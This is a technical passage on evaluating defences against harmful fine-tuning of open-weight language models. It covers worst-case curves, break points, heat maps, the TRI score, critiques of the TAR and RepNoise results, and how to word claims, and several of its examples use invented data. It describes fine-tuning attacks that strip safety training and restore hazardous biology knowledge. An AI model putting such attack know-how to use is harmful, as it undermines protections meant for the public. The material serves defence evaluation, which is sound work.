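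### Averages, bands and smoothing

Averaging over learning rates hides the strongest attack. In the invented data, the mean of the three defended runs is 0.24 at 300 steps, 0.36 at 1,000 and 0.46 at 3,000, so it crosses the threshold at 3,000 steps, ten times later than the worst-case curve. The control's mean also crosses ten times too late, at 300 steps. Because both errors are the same size, the ratio between the two models' break points happens to be correct.

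Qi and colleagues criticise the original TAR results for a similar reason. The TAR paper's main table reported the mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of fine-tuning on the same biology text. Only two attacks used LoRA, and both broke the defence. If two attacks raised accuracy to 68% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the mean would be 28%, which is close to chance. Dahlgren and Muhamed also average over four sets of attack data in the figures that plot safety and capability together.

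Adding a band for the standard error doesn't solve this. In the earlier example of five seeds with a mean of 0.25, the standard error is 0.11, so the band runs from 0.14 to 0.37. The whole band is below a threshold of 0.4, although one attack reached 0.70. The standard error measures uncertainty in the mean, so it shrinks with more runs, even if one run in five keeps succeeding.

A band from the lowest score to the highest is better for a worst-case claim. Qi and colleagues plot their RepNoise results this way, with a line for the mean of five seeds. The top of the band shows how harmful the model became in the worst run. The band tends to widen with more runs, so the defended model and the control need the same number of runs. For TAR they drew box plots, which can be awkward with five runs. Under the usual convention, a box plot of the five scores in that example would mark 0.70 as an outlier,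 and some software can omit outliers. With so few runs, plotting every one is simpler.

Smoothing causes a similar error along the budget axis. An attacker could keep the model from any checkpoint, but a score averaged over neighbouring checkpoints doesn't measure any one of those models. A three-point moving average of the defended run at 3 × 10⁻⁵ lowers its score at 1,000 steps from 0.45 to 0.38, which moves the break point from 1,000 steps to 3,000. If the curve is too jagged to read, the evaluator should score more prompts at each checkpoint or plot the worst-case curve, which has no dips.

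### Sparse checkpoints

A line between two checkpoints implies scores that nobody measured. In the example, the defended model crossed 0.4 somewhere between 100 and 300 steps, and the control somewhere between 10 and 30. The defended model could therefore have taken anywhere from about 3 to 30 times as many steps as the control. Straight lines on the log axis would put the defended model's crossing at 184 steps, about six times the control's, but the data don't support that precision.

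A staircase is a better way to draw the worst-case curve. It stays level until the next measured checkpoint, because an attacker with 200 steps can always obtain the 100-step model, but the 200-step model hasn't been measured. Apart from scoring noise, the staircase is a lower bound on how well the strongest of these attacks does. Markers at the measured budgets show how far apart the checkpoints were.

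More checkpoints around the crossing narrow the range in which the break point could lie. If each step count is 1.5 times the last, as in the 72-run experiment, the evaluator knows each break point to within a factor of 1.5. Dahlgren and Muhamed scored their models every 100 steps. In the invented data, the control has already reached 0.50 by step 100.

### Panels for harmfulness and capability

The evaluator can put most of this into two stacked panels that share a budget axis. The upper panel shows the two worst-case curves as thick step lines, the threshold as a horizontal line, and every individual run as a thin line behind them. Hollow markers can identify checkpoints below the capability floor. The thin lines show whether the worst case came from one lucky seed or from most of the attacks.

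The lower panel plots the capability of the same runs, with a line at the floor. It also needs a thick line for the capability of whichever model sets the worst-case score at each budget. The thick line can go up or down, because the attacker may switch from one run to another.

Leaving out capability makes little difference in the invented example. Without the floor, the defended worst-case curve would end at 0.50 and 0.52 instead of 0.48 and 0.50, and the break point would stay at 300 steps. But if the fastest run had already fallen below the floor by step 300, the best eligible score there would be the 0.30 from step 100, and the defended model wouldn't cross the threshold until 1,000 steps. The harmfulness scores would be the same in both cases, so a reader who saw only those scores couldn't tell which break point was right.

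Zloczower and colleagues' figures are the closest published ones to this layout. They plot harmfulness above capability, with one column for each learning rate and the undefended model in black. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, and a dotted line marks the end of the control's first pass through the data. But the figures have no worst-case curve. Each contains 42 lines (seven models, three learning rates and two scores), and readers have to compare three columns by eye to find the strongest attack at a given budget.

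### The heat map

A heat map adds a third panel, with learning rates as rows, step counts as columns, and colour showing the harmfulness in each cell. The first table in the example has two grids with this layout, but without the colours. The defended model and the control need separate maps with the same colour scale, and hatching can mark cells below the floor. Each cell should show the score at that exact step, unlike points on the worst-case curve, so that readers can see where harmfulness falls.

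Learning rates and step counts both increase by factors of about three, so moving one row down and one column left on the map keeps their product almost constant. On the control, the cells along one such diagonal score 0.40, 0.42 and 0.40, so its harmfulness depends almost entirely on the learning rate summed over the run. On the defended model, the scores rise from 0.12 to 0.20 to 0.30 along the diagonal from 1,000 steps at the lowest rate to 100 steps at the highest. This defence resists slow training better than fast training, even when the summed learning rate is nearly the same.

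The invented sweep also fails the edge check. At every budget from 30 to 300 steps, the highest rate tested does the most damage to both models, so the evaluator should add a row at 3 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate could lower either model's break point and change the tenfold delay. The problem is visible in the map, where the highest scores in those columns are in the bottom row, but not in the worst-case curve.

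Published results usually contain only slices of such a map. Qi and colleagues plot harmfulness against learning rate for RepNoise, with separate panels for 1,000 and 10,000 examples. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests whether fine-tuning can restore what unlearning removed, varies the learning rate with training fixed at one pass through the data and, separately, the length of training with the rate fixed at 10⁻⁵. These two slices can't show whether a rate that failed in one pass would have worked in ten. The format of the paper's tables is worth copying because each entry pairs the amount recovered with the model's remaining usefulness, so readers can tell rates that were too small to recover anything from rates that destroyed the model.

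*Distance Is Not Enough* also concludes that the attacker's optimiser matters more than the learning rate, because three of five optimiser settings didn't produce a working attack. But it tested all five at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which may not have suited some of them. Settling this would require testing each optimiser at a range of learning rates.

The same goes for training data. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) plots the effect of attacks on unlearned models across learning rates. Attacks with harmful data did the most damage between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and attacks with harmless data between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Combining the two in a single map would make the range of dangerous rates look wider than it is for either kind of attack.

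Readers also need to see the learning rates that didn't work. The main results in *Representation Noising* leave out rates below 3 × 10⁻⁵ because attacks at those rates didn't produce harmful models. Only an appendix covers the full range, from rates too low to work to rates that ruined the model's fluency. That lower limit applies to the attack lengths the developers tested, and a heat map would show whether lower rates were starting to work in the longest runs. Rosati and colleagues found that some unlearning methods slowed relearning only at the lower rates. Heat maps for such a method and its control would differ only in the rows for those rates.

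### What the caption must state

A reader should be able to interpret the figure without searching through an appendix. The caption therefore needs to give:

- the defended model, including its version, and the control
- the attack data, with the number of distinct examples and the batch size
- the training method, optimiser, schedule and every learning rate tested
- the unit on the budget axis, and whether it counts one run or the whole sweep
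- the number of seeds at each setting, and whether the two models had the same number of runs
- whether the points are checkpoints of long runs or finished runs of each length
- the harmfulness score, the judge and the number of prompts, and whether the evaluator rescored the winning models on new ones
- the capability test, the floor, and which model's score the floor is relative to
- the threshold, and whether a score equal to it counts as a crossing
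- what each line and band represents
- why the axis stops where it does

Some of these seem minor but can change the result. If a score of exactly 0.4 didn't count as a crossing, the control's break point in the invented data would move from 30 steps to 100, and the delay would drop from tenfold to threefold. A result that depends this much on a hundredth of a point needs more careful measurement, and the caption should at least let readers notice the problem.

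### Robustness curves for image classifiers

Researchers who study adversarial examples have plotted curves like these for years, usually showing a classifier's accuracy against the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to each image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the axis until the attack always succeeds. It also uses the curve to test the attack, since anything allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. If the success rate ever falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably flawed.

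In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 16 image classifiers, most of them with defences, against 15 attacks. They argued for plotting accuracy against both perturbation budget and attack strength, measured in iterations or queries to the model. They consider a defence that fails after 100 iterations more resistant than one that fails after 10, even if accuracy ends at zero for both. Break points distinguish between fine-tuning defences in the same way.

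Their results show why testing at a single budget is not enough. TRADES and PGD-AT are defences that train a classifier on adversarial examples. Against one iterative attack with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03, where pixel values run from 0 to 1), TRADES kept 56.8% accuracy and PGD-AT kept 48.3%. TRADES was still ahead at a budget of 0.05, but behind at 0.15. A table of results at 8/255 alone would not have shown this reversal.

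These curves can also hide a badly tuned attack. Dong and colleagues used the same attack settings for every defence and left their effect to later research. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence whose accuracy fell from 48% to 26% when the attackers tripled the step size. A curve at the original step size would have been as misleading as the invented defence at 10⁻⁵.

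A perturbation budget is only partly comparable to a fine-tuning budget because it limits how much the image may change, and a larger change doesn't necessarily take more work. A fine-tuning budget limits the work, so it is more like a limit on the number of iterations. The perturbation budget also keeps the image recognisable, but a step limit doesn't ensure that a fine-tuned model stays useful.

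Image curves also have a known end point. If the attacker may change every pixel by half the full range, any image can become solid grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Harmfulness has no such guaranteed end point within a practical budget. Its maximum also depends on the model and the judge, which is another reason to plot the control. More steps at the same learning rate can damage a model and lower its harmfulness score, so a fall is a sign of a faulty attack in the worst-case curve but not necessarily in a single run.

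*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends finding the best attack for each image separately and then averaging over the images. An attacker with several fine-tuned models could similarly put each question to all of them and keep the best answer. That would be at least as harmful as using any one model, so a worst-case curve based on single models could understate the danger. But an attacker can easily check whether a classifier gave the wrong label, while someone who needs help with chemistry may not know which answer is correct. Taking the highest judge score for each prompt would also pick up many of the judge's errors.

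The biggest difference is the number of attacks behind each point. Dong and colleagues attacked 10,000 images in one dataset and 1,000 in another, so each point on their curves summarises at least 1,000 separate attacks. A fine-tuned model scored on 1,000 prompts is the result of one attack, so scoring it on more prompts does not replace doing more fine-tuning runs.

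## Summary scores and claims drawn from the curve

An abstract has no room for a figure, so researchers usually reduce a curve to a single number, and other people quote that number. Which number they choose can matter as much as the learning rate.

### Several summaries of the same curves

The table applies the common summaries to the invented example from "Plotting the curve". Each summary uses the same three runs on each model.

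| Summary | Defended | Undefended |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness at the last step, slowest run only | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Harmfulness at the last step, averaged over three runs, ignoring the capability floor | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Worst case within 3,000 steps | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Break point at a threshold of 0.4 | 300 steps | 30 steps |
| Mean height of the worst-case curve, linear axis | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Mean height of the worst-case curve, log axis | 0.31 | 0.45 |

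A developer could cite the first row to claim that the defence cuts harmfulness by a third, while a critic could cite the third to claim that it does almost nothing.

The score at the last step is the easiest to compute and the least informative. It misses any earlier peak, and it is the same for a model whose defence failed at step 50 as for one whose defence held until step 2,900. The worst score within the budget captures the peak but not when it occurred. TamperBench's worst-case score, for example, doesn't show whether the strongest attack took 16 steps or 1,024.

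A break point does show the timing, but it depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Defended | Undefended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 steps | 30 steps | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 300 steps | 30 steps | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 steps | 100 steps | 30 |
| 0.52 | not reached | 300 steps | more than 10 |

An evaluator who picked the threshold after seeing the results could report anything from a threefold to a thirtyfold delay. The evaluator therefore has to choose the threshold beforehand, ideally by judging how harmful a model must be before it is useful to an attacker. If nobody can justify a single threshold, the evaluator should report the delay at several.

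The ratio also leaves out the scale. A tenfold delay adds almost no work for an attacker if it is from 30 steps to 300, but might make the attack infeasible if it is from 30,000 to 300,000. Reporting both break points and the worst case at the full budget is better. For the invented defence, that would be "harmful after 300 steps instead of 30, and almost as harmful as the control by 3,000".

### Area under the curve

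The area under a curve uses every checkpoint and needs no threshold. Dividing it by the width of the axis gives the mean height, which is easier to interpret but still depends on the choice of axis.

On a linear axis from 10 to 3,000 steps, the mean harmfulness is 0.47 for the defended model and 0.52 for the control, so the defence looks nearly useless. On a log axis, the same scores average 0.31 and 0.45, and the defence looks worthwhile. The averages change because the stretch between 1,000 and 3,000 steps, where both models are already harmful, takes up two thirds of the linear axis but only a fifth of the log axis.

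The result also depends on where the axis ends. If the evaluator had stopped at 300 steps, the means on a linear axis would have been 0.31 and 0.48. If the evaluator had continued to 30,000 steps and both models had stayed level, they would have been 0.50 and 0.53. Areas from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same range and the same kind of axis.

For worst-case curves, the area between the defended model and the control has a useful meaning. Let $W_u(b)$ and $W_d(b)$ be the undefended and defended curves at budget $b$, and let $b_u(h)$ and $b_d(h)$ be the break points at threshold $h$. Then

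$$\int \big[W_u(b) - W_d(b)\big] \, d(\ln b) = \int \ln \frac{b_d(h)}{b_u(h)} \, dh$$

as long as the evaluator cuts off both sides at the ends of the axis. The right-hand side adds up the logarithm of the delay over all thresholds, so the area on a log axis measures the typical ratio between break points. In the invented example, drawn as a staircase, the delay averages about fivefold over thresholds from 0.02 to 0.50.

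On a linear axis, the area measures the average number of extra steps instead, and a few high thresholds can dominate it. In the example, nearly two thirds of the gap comes from thresholds between 0.48 and 0.52, where the two models hardly differ in harmfulness but reach each threshold thousands of steps apart. A log axis is therefore better for computing the area, as it is for the figure.

### Reporting a break point that was never reached

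If harmfulness stays below the threshold throughout a 3,000-step test, the break point for those attacks is "more than 3,000 steps". Statisticians call a value like this censored, and the evaluator shouldn't replace it with 3,000.

Suppose one of five seeds crosses the threshold at 300 steps, another crosses at 700, and the other three have not crossed when training stops at 3,000. Entering 3,000 for those three gives a mean of 2,000 steps, but the true mean could be any number above that. The median can still be reported as "more than 3,000". For a worst-case claim, the evaluator needs only the smallest value, which is 300.

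A ratio can also be censored. If the control breaks at 30 steps and no attack breaks the defended model within 3,000, the delay is known only to be more than a hundredfold. If neither model breaks, there is no ratio to report, because the attack was too weak to test the defence.

A crossing at 300 steps proves that an attacker needs no more than 300, and no later experiment can raise that figure. A result of "more than 3,000" steps applies only to the attacks tested, so a better attack can overturn it. For example, the 10,000-step result for the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* didn't hold for Rosati and colleagues' attack, which took around 200 steps. A results table should list the attacks each lower bound covers.

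### The tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed combine safety and capability in a single area, which they call the tamper resistance integral, or TRI:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t) \, dt$$

Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and ARC (school science). The published scores are all below 0.4, so they must be averages over the attack, with the integral divided by the attack's length $T$.

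Every attack used full fine-tuning with AdamW at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and ran for 500 steps, with a test every 100 steps. The batch size was eight, so each attack processed 4,000 examples, an eighth as many as TAR's developers used in most of their 500-step attacks. Dahlgren and Muhamed repeated the attack with four datasets and ranked eleven models by their average score.

| Rank | Model | Added defence | TRI |
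|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3 Mini | none | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | none | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | none | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | none | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Representation rerouting (RR) | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | none | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | none | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.212 |
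| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | none | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR | 0.145 |

LAT disturbs a model's internal activations during safety training, and RR pushes its activations on harmful prompts away from their usual values.

Dahlgren and Muhamed favour the integral mainly because endpoint scores ignore how long a model resisted. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state. They also saw scores recover temporarily during attacks, so a single late measurement could mislead. They multiply safety by capability at each step because the separate areas under the safety and capability curves could both be high even if the model was never safe and capable at the same time. They prefer a product to an average because it falls sharply when either score does.

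A break point distinguishes a defence that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 400, while an endpoint score may be the same for both. It is also measured in training steps, which a reader can relate to an attacker's effort. For a worst-case claim, it is a mistake to count a temporary recovery as resistance, because an attacker can keep the checkpoint from before the recovery.

### What the integral rewards

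Four of the top five models are undefended, including the one ranked first. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's carefully selected synthetic training data may have made it robust, much as filtering did for the models in *Deep Ignorance*. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the formula can give a high score to a model that doesn't resist fine-tuning at all.

A model that gets the same share $a$ of questions right on every test, before and after the attack, scores $a(1-a)$. This score is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and peaks at 0.25 at 50%, so lowering the model's accuracy on every test from 70% to 50% would improve its score. A model can score above 0.25 only by doing better on ordinary questions than on biology, and it may have done so before the attack. Comparing each model's score at step 0 with its average score over the attack would show how much of the TRI has to do with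 tampering.

The formula also doesn't match the paper's definition of resistance, which concerns recovering dangerous knowledge that a developer has removed. No one had removed such knowledge from the eight undefended models. A multiple-choice knowledge test is a poor way to judge defences such as RR, which are meant to stop a model from producing harmful answers.

TAR's last place is partly a matter of scoring. Its average safety was 0.917, which means that it got only about 8% of the biology questions right. Random guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers much of the time. Its average capability of 0.144 suggests the same problem. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR often left out the answer letter, although most of its loss of ability remained after they corrected for this. (The text of *TamperTest* gives TAR's TRI as 0.161,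 not the 0.145 in the ranking, but TAR is last either way.)

A self-destruction defence would score badly even if it worked perfectly. Suppose an attack succeeds completely on an ordinary model, which ends with 70% accuracy on biology and 65% on everything else. Its score is then 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.20. A self-destructing model that collapses to guessing on four-option tests scores 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. The ordinary model scores slightly higher even though the attack succeeded completely on it and failed on the self-destructing model.

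The penalty is deliberate, because Dahlgren and Muhamed want a resistant model to keep its general abilities during the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR models lose general ability in the attacks that fail, but consider this acceptable because they see preserving it as the attacker's problem. They also point out that innocent users would have to keep dangerous material out of their own training data or end up with a poor model.

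Tamirisa and colleagues have the better argument about harmful attacks. Capability lost before release or during harmless fine-tuning should count against a defence, but if a model breaks only when somebody trains it to be dangerous, that is the outcome its developer wanted. A worst-case curve with a capability floor handles this correctly because it excludes the broken model.

### How stable the ranking is

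Dahlgren and Muhamed report that their rankings barely change with the attack data or the batch size, and conclude that the TRI captures something intrinsic to each model. They tested batch size on only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.314 with eight examples per step and 0.292 with four. That 0.022 difference is small next to the table's full range but more than four times the gap between third and fifth place. With the lower score, the undefended Llama would fall behind RR. LAT's lead of 0.005 over the undefended Llama is no evidence that LAT helps, especially since the two models come from different versions of Llama.

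The limited number of questions adds more uncertainty. The safety score has a standard error of up to 0.05, which becomes about 0.03 in the TRI of a model with a capability of 0.65. This error doesn't average out over the attack because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because all the models answered the same questions.

TamperTest didn't vary the learning rate, which could matter far more. When TAR's developers lowered it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy on the biology questions after the attack rose from 25% to 60%. The safety term in the TRI would fall from 0.75 to 0.40, and if capability stayed the same, the score at that point would nearly halve. TamperTest's only learning rate is also one of the two that TAR's developers simulated during training. A TRI at one learning rate describes only one row of the heat map,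 so evaluators who use it should compute it at every rate and report the lowest value.

### Averages over many attacks

An average over attacks depends on which attacks are included. Qi and colleagues criticised TAR's original mean because most of the 28 attacks were variations of the same one. They argue that a proper average has to account for such clustering, but for security they consider the worst case more important than any average.

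In the version they published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Tamirisa and colleagues responded to the finding about random seeds by averaging each attack over three seeds. They also chart the result of every attack. But the main table still gives a mean, now over 26 attacks on the biology model, 20 of which use the same biology text. Two of those 20 differ only in length from an attack simulated during training.

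Readers can use the chart to compare the mean with the strongest attack. In the table below, RMU is the ordinary unlearning method, and all values are percent accuracy on the relevant WMDP questions.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR, mean | TAR, strongest attack | RMU, mean | RMU, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 35.2 | 68 | 64.9 | 71 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.1 | 38 | 46.0 | 51 |
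| Computer security | 46.4 | 28.6 | 36 | 42.2 | 46 |

For biology, TAR beats RMU by 30 points on the mean but by only 3 points on the strongest attack. TAR's mean of 35.2 doesn't describe a typical attack, because most attacks either failed almost completely or did serious damage. Of the 26 attacks, 18 left accuracy at 30% or below and six raised it above 50%.

The mean depends on how the attack types are weighted. The two LoRA attacks averaged 65% and the 24 full fine-tuning attacks about 32%. If the two types counted equally, the mean would be about 49% instead of 35%. Neither weighting is correct if the attacker can choose the method.

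Worst-case results sometimes support the defence rather than its critics. The strongest attack on the chemistry version of TAR reached only 38%, compared with 51% for RMU, and the gap is similar for the computer security version. These are TAR's best results, and they are more convincing than the mean scores. But each figure is an average over three seeds, so a single run may have scored higher, and the developers tried only 24 attacks on these two versions.

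Tamirisa and colleagues also suggest measuring progress by the number and strength of existing attacks that a defence withstands. A count has the same weakness as an average, because anyone can raise it by adding variations of an attack that already fails. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of the attacks after finding that these broke earlier versions of TAR. This is good practice for building a defence, but it means the final score includes attacks the developers had already worked to defeat.

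### How TAR's headline claim changed

In the abstract of the early version, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that adversaries could not remove TAR's safeguards even after thousands of steps. In the introduction, they reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps from a set of 28 adversaries, though most attacks ran for 1,000 steps.

In the ICLR version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps and test 26 adversaries. They lowered their example of a reasonable limit on the attacker from a range of 1,000 to 5,000 steps to 500 steps. In the abstract, they replaced the claim that tamper-resistance is a tractable problem with the weaker claim that progress on it is possible, although they still call the problem tractable later in the paper. They had described the damage to ordinary abilities as a modest trade-off in the early version, and now report an average loss of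 10.6 percentage points.

The revision followed the discovery that results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training data. It made the claim much more accurate, and other developers should follow the example. But the abstract's wording is still too strong. It keeps the word "cannot", although LoRA raised the biology model's accuracy to 68% in 500 steps, almost the level of the undefended model. The developers do acknowledge later in the paper that TAR's robustness varies against LoRA and some learning rates. Because the LoRA failure occurs within the reduced number of steps, the claim needed a narrower list of attacks as well as fewer steps.

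### Developers' claims and independent tests

The history of TAR fits a wider pattern. According to Hossain and colleagues, Stephen Casper and colleagues observed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) that developers often claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent tests find that they withstand several hundred. The claimed figure can therefore be more than ten times the independent one.

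Part of this gap exists because developers and outside teams measure different things. A developer typically reports how long a defence held against a chosen set of attacks, which is a lower bound for those attacks. An outside team reports the shortest successful attack it found, which is an upper bound on what an attacker needs. Both can be correct. Outside teams also know how the defence works and can design an attack around its weak point, as Qi and colleagues did when they noticed TAR's loss spike and lengthened the warm-up.

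Publication bias may widen the gap. A team that breaks a defence has much more to report than a team that fails to, so the published retests probably include too many successful attacks.

For these reasons, it is better to treat a developer's figure as provisional until someone outside the project has run a full sweep, since dividing the figure by ten won't correct it. If the two results conflict, the independent one deserves much more weight.

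### Wording a bounded claim

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state whether they offer robustness to harmless changes, to a limited set of attacks, or to any adversary. Their comparison with safes shows how to state a claim about a limited set of attacks. The TL-15 rating specifies an expert attacker, a limited set of tools and a time of 15 minutes, and the test has a clear criterion for failure.

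A claim about a fine-tuning defence can specify the same things. With invented figures, it might read:

> None of 100 attacks on version 1.0 of the model raised its StrongREJECT score to 0.4 while keeping at least 90% of the undefended model's MMLU-Pro accuracy. Each attack ran for up to 3,000 steps on 10,000 harmful examples. The same attacks raised the undefended model's StrongREJECT score above 0.4 within 30 steps. The runs covered full fine-tuning and LoRA with AdamW, at five peak learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, under two schedules and with five seeds each. The evaluators knew how the defence worked and adapted the schedules to it.

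An abstract could shorten this to "withstood 3,000 steps of fine-tuning in 100 runs at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, compared with 30 steps for the undefended model". This still includes the step budget, the learning-rate range and the control. If one run had broken the defence at 300 steps, the abstract should report it, even if the other 99 had failed.

The comparison with safes does not extend to time limits. A safe that resists a break-in for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm can bring somebody before the time is up. Nothing interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model, so resisting 3,000 steps of fine-tuning is useful only if that many steps would cost enough to stop somebody. A developer can make this clear by reporting the compute or the price alongside the step count.

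Some common descriptions of defences go beyond what a score can support. Qi and colleagues warn against describing a defence as "unlearning" or "removing" information, since training on unrelated text brought much of it back for both RepNoise and TAR. Another team can check that the model scored 25% on these questions in this format, but "the model no longer has the knowledge" is a theory about why it got that score. "Tamper-resistant" is also too broad, because a curve plotted against fine-tuning steps does not measure resistance to other ways of changing a model.
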